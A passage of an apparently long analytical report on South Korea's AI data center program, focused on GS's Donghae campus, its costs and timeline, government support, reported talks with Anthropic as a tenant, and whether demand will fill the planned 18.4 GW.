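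Lee has chaired regular meetings to check on progress. At the fourth, on November 12, he said six of the eight companies investing in Chungcheong had started in earnest. He also said 112 firms would add 23.6 trillion won to the 392 trillion won already planned there, according to *李 "충청권 메가프로젝트, 112개 기업 23.6조 원 추가 투자* (문, 2026). The 392 trillion won is nearly five times the HBM figure in the table, so officials evidently count far more than HBM in the Chungcheong megaproject.

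### The 18.4 GW target

The government's target for data centers is simply the sum of three companies' plans:

SK 15 GW + GS 2.4 GW + Naver 1 GW = 18.4 GW.

GS and Naver are to build only in the first phase, which totals 8.4 GW. SK is to build 5 GW in that phase and all 10 GW of the second, from 2029 to 2035. SK therefore accounts for more than 80% of the national target, but it does not yet have all the money. According to Reuters, its telecom company, SK Telecom, said in a regulatory filing that it was considering funding from foreign technology companies and overseas capital. Some experts also doubt that there are enough customers (김, 2026, *데이터센터 18.4GW 짓는다는 정부… “수요 절반은 뻥튀기*).

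The cost figures don't fit together well. The first phase works out at about 65 trillion won per GW, compared with 50 trillion for Donghae. The second phase would add 10 GW for about 450 trillion won, or 45 trillion per GW. SK values its own 15 GW at about 1,000 trillion won, while the government values all 18.4 GW at "more than" 1,000 trillion. Adding GS's 120 trillion and any amount for Naver to SK's figure takes the total past 1,100 trillion.

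The first phase will probably also be late. The government wants all 8.4 GW by 2029. One newspaper's date for GS's phase two is 2030, and Naver has a date for only 200 MW of its gigawatt. Without those two pieces,

8.4 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 6.4 GW

would be the most the country could have by the end of 2029, and only if SK finished all of its 5 GW. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, says the group has secured land and power for that much. But the part clearly under construction, in Ulsan, is 103 MW. Reuters reports that the government expected construction in the first phase to begin by the first half of 2028. Any site that starts that late would have about 18 months to finish.

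The government also wants South Korea to be the largest AI hub in the Asia-Pacific by 2030, according to Han. The country had just over 2 GW of data centers in 2024, so the whole first phase would bring it to about 10 GW. China had more than 25 GW in mid-2025, although much of that is for ordinary computing. South Korea could meet the goal only if China is not counted.

### Donghae among the other projects

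| Project | Who is building it | Next stage | Status | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sejong | Naver, with Nvidia and the investor Brookfield | 55 MW, then 200 MW | Expansion of a working data center | First half of 2027; 200 MW by 2028 |
| Ulsan | SK and Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 103 MW | Under construction since August 2025 | In stages from late 2027; all by 2029 |
| National AI Computing Center, Haenam | A public-private company led by Samsung SDS | 40 MW | Under construction since August 2026 | 2028 |
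| Donghae | GS | 100 MW, then 1.2 GW | Under construction since November 2026 | Second quarter of 2028; 1.2 GW by 2029 |

Donghae has by far the largest plan in the table, but its first block is about the same size as the Ulsan project and should open later.

Ulsan is the most useful comparison, because SK had a partner before it started building. Chey proposed the project on a visit to the United States in June 2024 and reached an agreement with Amazon the following March, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan* (2025). A nearby gas plant owned by an SK company is to supply the electricity. GS broke ground without naming a customer or a power source.

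The Ulsan center will cost 7 trillion won and hold 60,000 GPUs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group, AWS join hands to build $5.13 billion AI data center* (2025). That cost works out to 68 trillion won per GW, which is more evidence that GS's figure of 50 trillion won is low.

The Haenam center is the one that most resembles a public facility. Han (2026), in *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War*, reports that it will cost over 2 trillion won between 2026 and 2030 and have 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028. Its owner is a joint company whose members include Samsung SDS, Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecom company KT and the regional government. The center is due to start providing computing power to South Korean companies and research institutions in 2027, at first using machines in an existing Samsung SDS data center. KEPCO and local authorities have confirmed its 40 MW power supply.

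Naver plans to run roughly 100,000 Nvidia GPUs on 200 MW in Sejong, or 2 kW per GPU, including its share of the site's other power use. At that rate, phase one of the Donghae campus could hold about 600,000 GPUs, 40 times as many as the national center.

#### In what sense is Donghae first?

The science ministry describes Donghae as the first *gigawatt-scale* AI data center in the megaprojects to start construction. SK started building its 103 MW data center in Ulsan 15 months earlier. *울산 SK AI데이터센터 찾은 李…“韓 AX는 AI 고속도로가 열 것”* (최, 2026) describes that center as part of the megaprojects too, but it is too small to count as gigawatt-scale.

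But SK also plans to reach 1 GW in Ulsan, and GS has a building permit for only 100 MW in Donghae. Each site has about 100 MW under way and plans for much more. Donghae comes first only because GS counts all 1.2 GW of phase one as a single project that has now started.

Gangwon Province goes further and calls Donghae the country's first gigawatt-class data center, 배 reports. This may well be true, since construction of the 3 GW project in Haenam had apparently not begun, but the claim depends on the same way of counting.

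The projects will also compete for workers. On his visit to Ulsan a week before the groundbreaking, Lee said that workers for advanced facilities were already scarce and that more data centers would worsen the shortage. He promised that ministries would look for a solution, according to 김 (2026), in *李, 울산 SK 데이터센터 찾아 "세계 AI 경쟁, 속도가 생명*. GS will need the most workers in 2028 and 2029, when SK, Naver and the chipmakers should also be building.

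### What the government can use to keep the pledge

The table lists the government's main tools and their use by early December 2026.

| Tool | What the government has done | Effect on Donghae |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | In June the science ministry was considering aid for AI data centers in the 2027 budget | No spending reported |
| Investment funds | The National Growth Fund approved 4.3 trillion won for five projects in November | None; no GS project among them |
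| GPU purchases | 10,000 GPUs in the 2025 supplementary budget; 15,000 AI chips planned for Haenam | None so far |
| Legislation | The special act on AI data centers passed in May and takes effect in March 2027 | May speed up later permits |
| Coordination | A director in the presidential office, a task force and an industry alliance | Help with sites, power and permits |
| South Korean models | GPUs for a few selected teams | Indirect, if those teams rent space |
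| South Korean chips | Research money, and a test area in Haenam | GS has not said which chips it will use |
| Foreign agreements | Lee's summit in San Francisco in July | No GS deal reported |

**Coordination** has gone furthest. The task force meets monthly and brings together the science, industry, energy and land ministries and the financial regulator, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 지원을 위한 범부처 종합 지원 TF 본격 가동* (2026). In August Lee told officials to carry out all administrative steps at the same time. He wanted them to move "with the speed of lightning", according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026).

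The industry alliance, launched on July 29, may outlast Lee's meetings. Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 국가 전략 산업화를 위한 ‘AI 데이터센터 얼라이언스’ 본격 가동* (2026) records that lawmakers from both main parties attended the launch and supported its aims. Lee's term ends in June 2030, so a different president will be in office for most of the second phase.

The government has been more cautious with money. It has bought GPUs, but far too few to fill a campus like the one in Donghae. Under an October 2025 agreement with Nvidia, it planned to install about 50,000 GPUs at the national center and with South Korean cloud companies. At 2 kW each, they would need 100 MW, as much as GS's first block.

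The government has supported AI models through a contest. In June 2025 the science ministry said it would choose up to five teams and give them access to the 10,000 GPUs to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The ministry picked five teams that August and dropped two, Naver Cloud and the game company NC's AI unit, in January 2026. Although Naver has more computing power than most South Korean companies, its model included a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the ministry ruled that the model was not original enough.

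According to Theresia, the new data centers are to give priority to South Korean AI chips and software. The government hopes companies such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions can win part of the inference market. But the data centers' customers will want the chips their software already runs on, which are mostly Nvidia's. Officials could subsidize customers who choose South Korean chips. Requiring those chips would make the country much less attractive to the foreign companies Lee wants to bring in.

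### The San Francisco summit

On July 24, 2026, Lee appeared on stage in San Francisco with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom. He presented a "San Francisco AI Declaration" and asked for investment in South Korean chips, data centers and physical AI. NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* describes the main agreements:

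- Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia agreed to expand the Sejong data center to 200 MW.
- SK and Nvidia announced plans for a partnership worth more than $500 billion.
- Nvidia and KAIST, a leading science university, set up a joint laboratory in Seoul for AI agents.

The SK partnership is worth more than 700 trillion won, which exceeds the first phase of the data center program. However, Nvidia says the partnership is meant to serve global demand for computing, so some of the money may go to other countries. The partnership is also still a plan, and the published summary does not break the total down into firm orders.

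Nvidia's account does not mention GS. This is not surprising, because GS had presented its campus less than a month earlier, but SK and Naver now have a clear lead in finding foreign partners. Altman and Amodei praised South Korea's role in AI. Nvidia's account mentions no promise from either of them to rent computing power there, though it concentrates on Nvidia's own business.

### Washington and state support for exports

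The government wants the megaprojects to create exports as well as computing power. Its data center strategy aims partly to turn the suppliers of power, cooling and other equipment into export industries, according to Shin & Kim. At the alliance's launch, officials and executives described AI data centers as an "export factory" for intelligence, a phrase from the headline of Han's *Let's Seize the 3- to 5-Year 'Golden Window'* (2026).

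Korea Pro notes that this is happening as Washington scrutinizes government support for exports. Under US trade law, the Commerce Department can impose a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets a foreign subsidy, if the subsidy favors particular companies or industries and the subsidized imports harm American producers.

Cheap electricity can count as such a subsidy. In 2023 the department set a duty of about 1% on steel plate from Hyundai Steel, partly because it considered KEPCO's industrial electricity too cheap. A US trade court later sent that reasoning back for review. The special electricity tariff the government has promised AI data centers could raise a similar question about whether it is a subsidy.

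GS itself faces little risk, because countervailing duties apply to goods and a data center sells a service. Makers of transformers, cooling equipment and chips are more exposed, especially if the government pays them to supply South Korean data centers and then promotes the same products abroad. Faster permits and new power lines are safer forms of support because they help many kinds of users. Officials have made a complaint easier to argue by saying openly that they want exports.

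### Do data centers make a country a leader in AI?

Lee's pledge is based on the assumption that building data centers quickly will help make South Korea a leading AI country. Some evidence supports this. 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a paper the government's AI committee considered in February 2025, found that the country had far too little computing power to develop high-performance models. A company without enough GPUs will fall behind, however good its researchers are.

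The same paper also found that South Korean models were still at least a year behind those of the United States and that the country had too few advanced AI specialists. More computing power would help narrow the gap only if South Korean developers got to use it, and it would do little about the shortage of specialists.

South Korean developers can also rent GPUs in other countries. A domestic data center matters most when foreign capacity is scarce, or when data should not leave the country, as with military or medical records. It also places the building and its operator under the jurisdiction of South Korean courts. That doesn't fully protect the data if the operator is American, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that US companies control abroad. AWS is SK's partner in Ulsan, so the law could apply to data AWS holds there.

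South Korea would still depend on foreign chips with a campus in Donghae. Nvidia designs most of the processors that such a campus would use, and the US government decides where Nvidia may sell them. By Huang's figures, well over half the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity is spent on Nvidia's products. Some of that money returns to South Korea because SK hynix and Samsung supply Nvidia with memory.

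Lee argued in Ulsan that data centers are a major source of demand for semiconductors. This is true, but it is a weak reason to build them in South Korea, because SK hynix sells the same memory whether Nvidia's processors end up in Donghae or Texas. The argument is stronger for FuriosaAI, Rebellions and other small chip designers, which need a first large customer to prove that their products work. It is also reasonable for makers of cooling and power equipment, which can show foreign buyers a working site.

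People often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of talent mattering more than scale. It trained the model behind its early 2025 breakthrough on about 2,000 GPUs, which would need roughly 4 MW at Naver's ratio. That number excludes earlier experiments, and leading developers now use far more computing power. Still, Donghae's first block could hold about 25 times as many GPUs. If they could afford the rent, South Korea's best model developers would gain a great deal from a small part of the campus.

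Johor, in Malaysia, attracted its data centers largely by offering land and power close to Singapore, and Malaysia has not become a leading developer of AI models. Donghae could follow the same path if foreign companies rent most of it to run their own models. South Korea would then earn rent, some taxes and orders for equipment. That may be a good investment, but it is not the AI leadership Lee described.

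### How close is South Korea to the top three?

South Korea is among the strongest countries in AI after the United States and China, but no single ranking can establish whether it is third. Tortoise Media, a British news company, placed it sixth in its 2024 Global AI Index. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, using 2024 data, placed it fourth, behind the United States, China and India. Both rankings predate the megaprojects. They combine measures such as research, investment and talent, so a country's rank depends on how much weight each measure gets.

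In Stanford's ranking, the United States scored about 79, China 37, India 22 and South Korea 17. Third place is therefore within South Korea's reach, but a country could take it and still be very far behind the first two, so "top three" may wrongly suggest a group of equals.

Data centers are only part of the government's AI action plan for 2026–2028, which covers 12 areas. One is the "AI highway", the plan's name for computing and network infrastructure. Others include talent, models, regulation, industry, defense and public services.

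South Korea's strongest claim to a top-three place today is in hardware, because it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The megaprojects build on that strength, and the largest share of their money goes to memory plants. The Donghae campus would add computing capacity, where the country is much weaker, but only 100 MW of it is due before the second half of 2028.

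## Who will use the computing power?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly committed to using the Donghae campus, and GS had not announced a chip supplier. The press had named one possible tenant, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, but neither Anthropic nor GS had confirmed any talks.

The same uncertainty affects the whole national program. Critics think the country is planning far more computing capacity than its own users need. Supporters expect foreign AI companies to rent much of it.

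### The talks with Anthropic

Two days after the groundbreaking, the Korea Economic Daily cited investment-banking sources as saying that Anthropic was negotiating to become the anchor tenant, the large first customer whose rent helps a developer borrow. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026) relays the newspaper's claims that the two sides were discussing specific terms, had exclusive negotiating rights for a period and were close to a contract.

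An early version of the report also mentioned a letter of intent, and 윤 (2026), in *[특징주] GS, 앤트로픽 동해 AI 데이터센터 임차 협의에 6%↑* repeated that detail on December 1. The newspaper's later version says only that the talks are close to signing, so Voltgrid News treats the letter as unproven. Even if the letter exists, such letters usually leave both sides free to walk away.

No report gives the size, price, length or start date of a lease. Anthropic might take only the first 100 MW or all of phase one, which is twelve times as much. Investors reacted anyway, and GS's shares were up almost 7% in early trading on December 1, 윤 reports.

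The story is plausible because it fits how Anthropic reportedly wants to buy computing power. The Korea Economic Daily reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes an approach called "Anthropic Direct". Under this approach, Anthropic would contract for data center space and GPUs itself instead of going through the three large cloud companies. The newspaper says Anthropic first looked at other South Korean sites, including the southeastern industrial city of Gumi.

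Under that kind of lease, Anthropic would choose the chips, which may be why GS has not named a supplier. The government hopes the new data centers will favor South Korean chips, but Anthropic would be unlikely to do so, since its models run mainly on processors from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

GS also wants other large technology companies as tenants. It has hired the American bank JPMorgan to find them and Samil PwC to review whether the project is viable. It wants tenants to join a joint venture that would own the leasing and operating company. The Korea Economic Daily's English edition says Anthropic could take a stake. That would help GS because a tenant that owns part of the business loses money if it leaves the buildings empty.

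At the groundbreaking, Lee said he hoped for early foreign investment, but he did not name any companies. A lease with Anthropic would give him much of that investment.

### Why critics doubt the demand

South Korea had at least 325 working data centers in 2024, with a total capacity of a little over 2 GW. The government wants to add 18.4 GW by 2035, more than nine times that capacity.

Kim Byung-kwon, who heads the Green Transition Institute, a South Korean climate think tank, said he did not expect domestic demand to surge on that scale. He also pointed out that SK and GS do not own enough GPUs to run such large data centers, and concluded that they probably intend to rent the centers to large foreign technology companies.

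The missing GPUs are weak evidence, because it makes no sense to buy chips years before there is a building to put them in. Kim's doubt about domestic demand is harder to answer. The 18.4 GW target is the sum of three companies' construction plans, not a forecast of South Korean demand. The government's own electricity plan projected a peak of only 6.2 GW in 2038.

World demand gives another way to check the plan. A United Nations University report that 손 cites put the electricity use of the world's data centers at 448 TWh in 2025 and expected 945 TWh in 2030, an increase of 497 TWh. At 80% load, the first phase of South Korea's program would use

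8.4 GW × 80% × 8,760 hours ≈ 59 TWh a year.

That is 12% of the expected global increase. South Korea's data centers used 5 TWh in 2023, roughly 1% of the world total. For the first phase to fill up on time, the country would need to win a share of new demand about ten times its share of existing use. This could happen, since AI companies go where they can get power, but it would be a remarkable change in four years.

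According to 손's headline, the program is sowing the seeds of conflict. If the users are abroad, people near the data centers put up with the noise, heat and water use for somebody else's benefit. In 2023, during Uruguay's worst drought in more than 70 years, residents fiercely opposed a Google data center that needed 7.6 million liters of water a day. South Koreans might accept a nearby data center more readily if it ran software for hospitals or local manufacturers than if it answered questions for users in California.

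A shortfall in demand could also leave buildings empty and power lines underused. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese outlets, that as much as 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. Many investors there had rushed in without customers, experience or a good location.

### Why supporters expect customers

Supporters can point to how much computing power AI companies are buying. By late August 2026, Anthropic alone had committed about $315 billion during the year to secure more than 6 GW, according to Financial News' *Anthropic Signs 6.2 Trillion Won AIDC Deal* (2026). That is about three times the capacity of every data center in South Korea in 2024. The contracts run for six to ten years. The latest was a six-year deal with the British company Nscale for 460 MW, at a price of $45 billion. (That is about 62 trillion won, so the headline is off by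 a factor of ten.)

These signed deals for computing power are much better evidence than a forecast, but they show global demand rather than demand for computing power in Donghae specifically. Anthropic's partnership with the investors Macquarie and GIC, which will develop data centers and lease them to the company, will initially focus on the United States, according to Macquarie (2026). Anthropic has also signed a lease at a planned 2.16 GW campus near Brisbane, Australia. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, expects that site to start operating in 2027, a year before GS's first block. In the weeks before the Donghae report, Voltgrid News covered similar talks over sites in Edmonton, Canada, and at Japanese power plants.

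Foreign companies have made plans in South Korea too, mostly with SK. At the San Francisco summit in July, SK Telecom and Anthropic signed a preliminary agreement on a gigawatt-class data center in South Korea (박, 2026, *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력*). SK Telecom also plans up to 2 GW of data centers using Nvidia's chips, starting in stages from 2027. In September, SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said the planned data center expansion in Ulsan was nearing 900 MW and talks with global technology companies were moving quickly (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*, Korea Times).

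The domestic deals are smaller but firmer. KT Cloud has leased all 60 MW of the data center in Gunsan and, according to Voltgrid News, another 60 MW in Ansan, near Seoul. In October, Naver signed a financing agreement for up to $9 billion, which completed the funding for its 200 MW in Sejong, according to the directory Baxtel.

| User | Location and developer | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
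| Amazon Web Services | Ulsan, SK | 103 MW | Partnership agreed; under construction |
| Naver | Sejong, Naver | 200 MW | Financed |
| KT Cloud | Gunsan and Ansan | 120 MW | Leased |
| Unnamed global companies | Ulsan expansion, SK | Nearly 900 MW | In talks in September |
| Anthropic | Site unknown, SK Telecom | About 1 GW | Preliminary agreement in July |
| Anthropic | Donghae, GS | Unknown | Reported talks; unconfirmed |

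The first three rows add up to 423 MW, about 5% of the 8.4 GW the government wants in the first phase. The other three could add more than 2 GW, but Anthropic appears twice. It may want both sites or may be comparing them, so a total of South Korea's foreign demand based on press reports could easily include the same gigawatt twice.

#### Demand at home

South Koreans are enthusiastic users of AI. When Anthropic announced partnerships around its new Seoul office, it ranked the country among the top dozen in the world for use of Claude.ai, much of it for technical and creative work. Han adds that the number of tokens, the small units of text that models process, is surging, which makes access to computing power important for companies' competitiveness.

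Neither source shows that this demand needs gigawatts in South Korea. Koreans can already use Claude without an Anthropic data center in the country.

Industry could become a larger source of demand. According to Nvidia, Hyundai is building robots and self-driving systems on 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, which would need about 100 MW at Naver's ratio of 2 kW per GPU. Manufacturers may want computing nearby if their robots depend on it for quick decisions, or to keep production data in the country. But filling phase one of Donghae would take twelve customers of Hyundai's size, and South Korea has few companies that large.

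#### Selling computing to Asia

If domestic demand is too small, South Korea can sell computing power abroad. *SK data center bet sets sights on intelligence exports* (Wang, 2026) describes such exports as the aim of SK's plans.

Distance is a minor obstacle to serving users elsewhere in Asia. A signal takes only about 60 milliseconds to travel to Singapore and back, through more than 6,000 km of fiber each way. But a data center in Malaysia or Australia can serve users across Asia almost as well, so South Korea would have to win customers on cost, reliability or speed of construction.

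It also matters what the country exports. Nscale's contract works out at

62 trillion won ÷ 0.46 GW ÷ 6 years ≈ 22.5 trillion won per GW per year.

That price almost certainly includes the chips, because it is far above the cost of a building. If GS only rents out space, it will earn much less. At a yearly rent of 10% of the facilities' cost, the tenant would pay 1.25 trillion won per GW, plus about 1.2 trillion won for electricity at KEPCO's current rate and 80% load. South Korean companies would collect roughly 2.5 trillion won a year, or 11% of the value of the computing. This would still be a large export for Gangwon, but most of the value would go to the companies that own the chips and models.

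The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026) reports that $750 billion of the summit's $950 billion total consists of semiconductors that SK will supply. Customers can install those chips anywhere in the world, so the $750 billion is not evidence of demand for data centers in South Korea.

### How much does the electricity price matter?

Data centers in South Korea pay around 173 won per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a rival country offers 110 won. A tenant using 1 GW at 80% load would save

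7.0 billion kWh × 63 won ≈ 440 billion won a year

by going there. This is only 2% of the value of the computing at Nscale's price. One month of delay on 1 GW would cost the tenant computing worth about 1.9 trillion won, more than four years of the savings on electricity. As long as computing power is scarce, an AI company should care much more about when a site opens than about its electricity rate.

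The same 63 won is a serious problem for GS, which would have to cut its assumed rent by about a third to match the rival's total price. During a shortage, the electricity price therefore has a limited effect on whether foreign tenants come, but it greatly affects how much GS earns from them. If the shortage ends, tenants will have time to compare prices, and expensive electricity could drive them away.

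The timetable matters to both sides of the argument because GS's first 100 MW opens in 2028 and most of phase one won't open until 2029. Supporters have good evidence of a shortage in 2026 but much less evidence about 2029, when the many other campuses now under construction should also be open.

### How many announced data centers get built?

A KEPCO audit in 2023 examined about 1,000 requests for data center power in South Korea from the previous three years. It found that around two thirds came from people interested mainly in property development, who could sell land for more once it had a promised electricity supply.

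Plans for data centers in Ohio shrank after developers had to back them with money. In 2025 the state's regulator let the utility AEP Ohio require large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. The utility's list of proposed projects fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. If South Korea's 18.4 GW shrank by the same proportion, about 8 GW would remain, which is still four times what the country had in 2024.

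The comparison is rough. The South Korean plans come from three large conglomerates, which are more likely to build than land speculators are. But SK alone accounts for 15 GW, so most of the program could disappear if SK changed its plans.

In its World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth, Asianet Newsable reported. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to go ahead.

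The limits the agency describes support the critics' suspicion of announced gigawatts. But these are limits on supply, so a site that can get power should find customers more easily. The best argument for Donghae is the east coast's spare generating capacity, provided KEPCO can deliver that power to the campus before tenants find it elsewhere.

### Who loses if the customers don't come?

If too few tenants came, GS's shareholders and lenders would be the first to lose money, which gives them a strong reason to build in stages. GS can leave the second building unbuilt if no tenant wants it, so a half-finished campus in Donghae is more likely than 1.2 GW of empty halls.

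The grid is harder to build in stages. KEPCO has to plan high-voltage substations years before the tenants arrive, and this equipment lasts for decades. If KEPCO prepares for 1.2 GW and the campus uses only 300 MW, its other customers could pay for much of the unused capacity through their bills. The long lines to Seoul would be useful either way, so the risk is mainly in the substations and local lines that serve the campus.

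A signed lease would reduce this risk but not remove it. If a tenant took the first block in 2028 for six years, the lease would end in 2034, when the building and its substation would still have most of their useful lives left. A minimum payment like Ohio's would protect households for longer. It would also make Donghae more expensive for GS, so the company and other electricity users have opposite interests in the terms. No published agreement specifies who would pay.

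South Korea's largest chipmakers already depend heavily on selling memory for AI servers. If the AI boom ended, those sales would fall and the data centers would empty at the same time, so each new campus makes the country more dependent on demand for AI.
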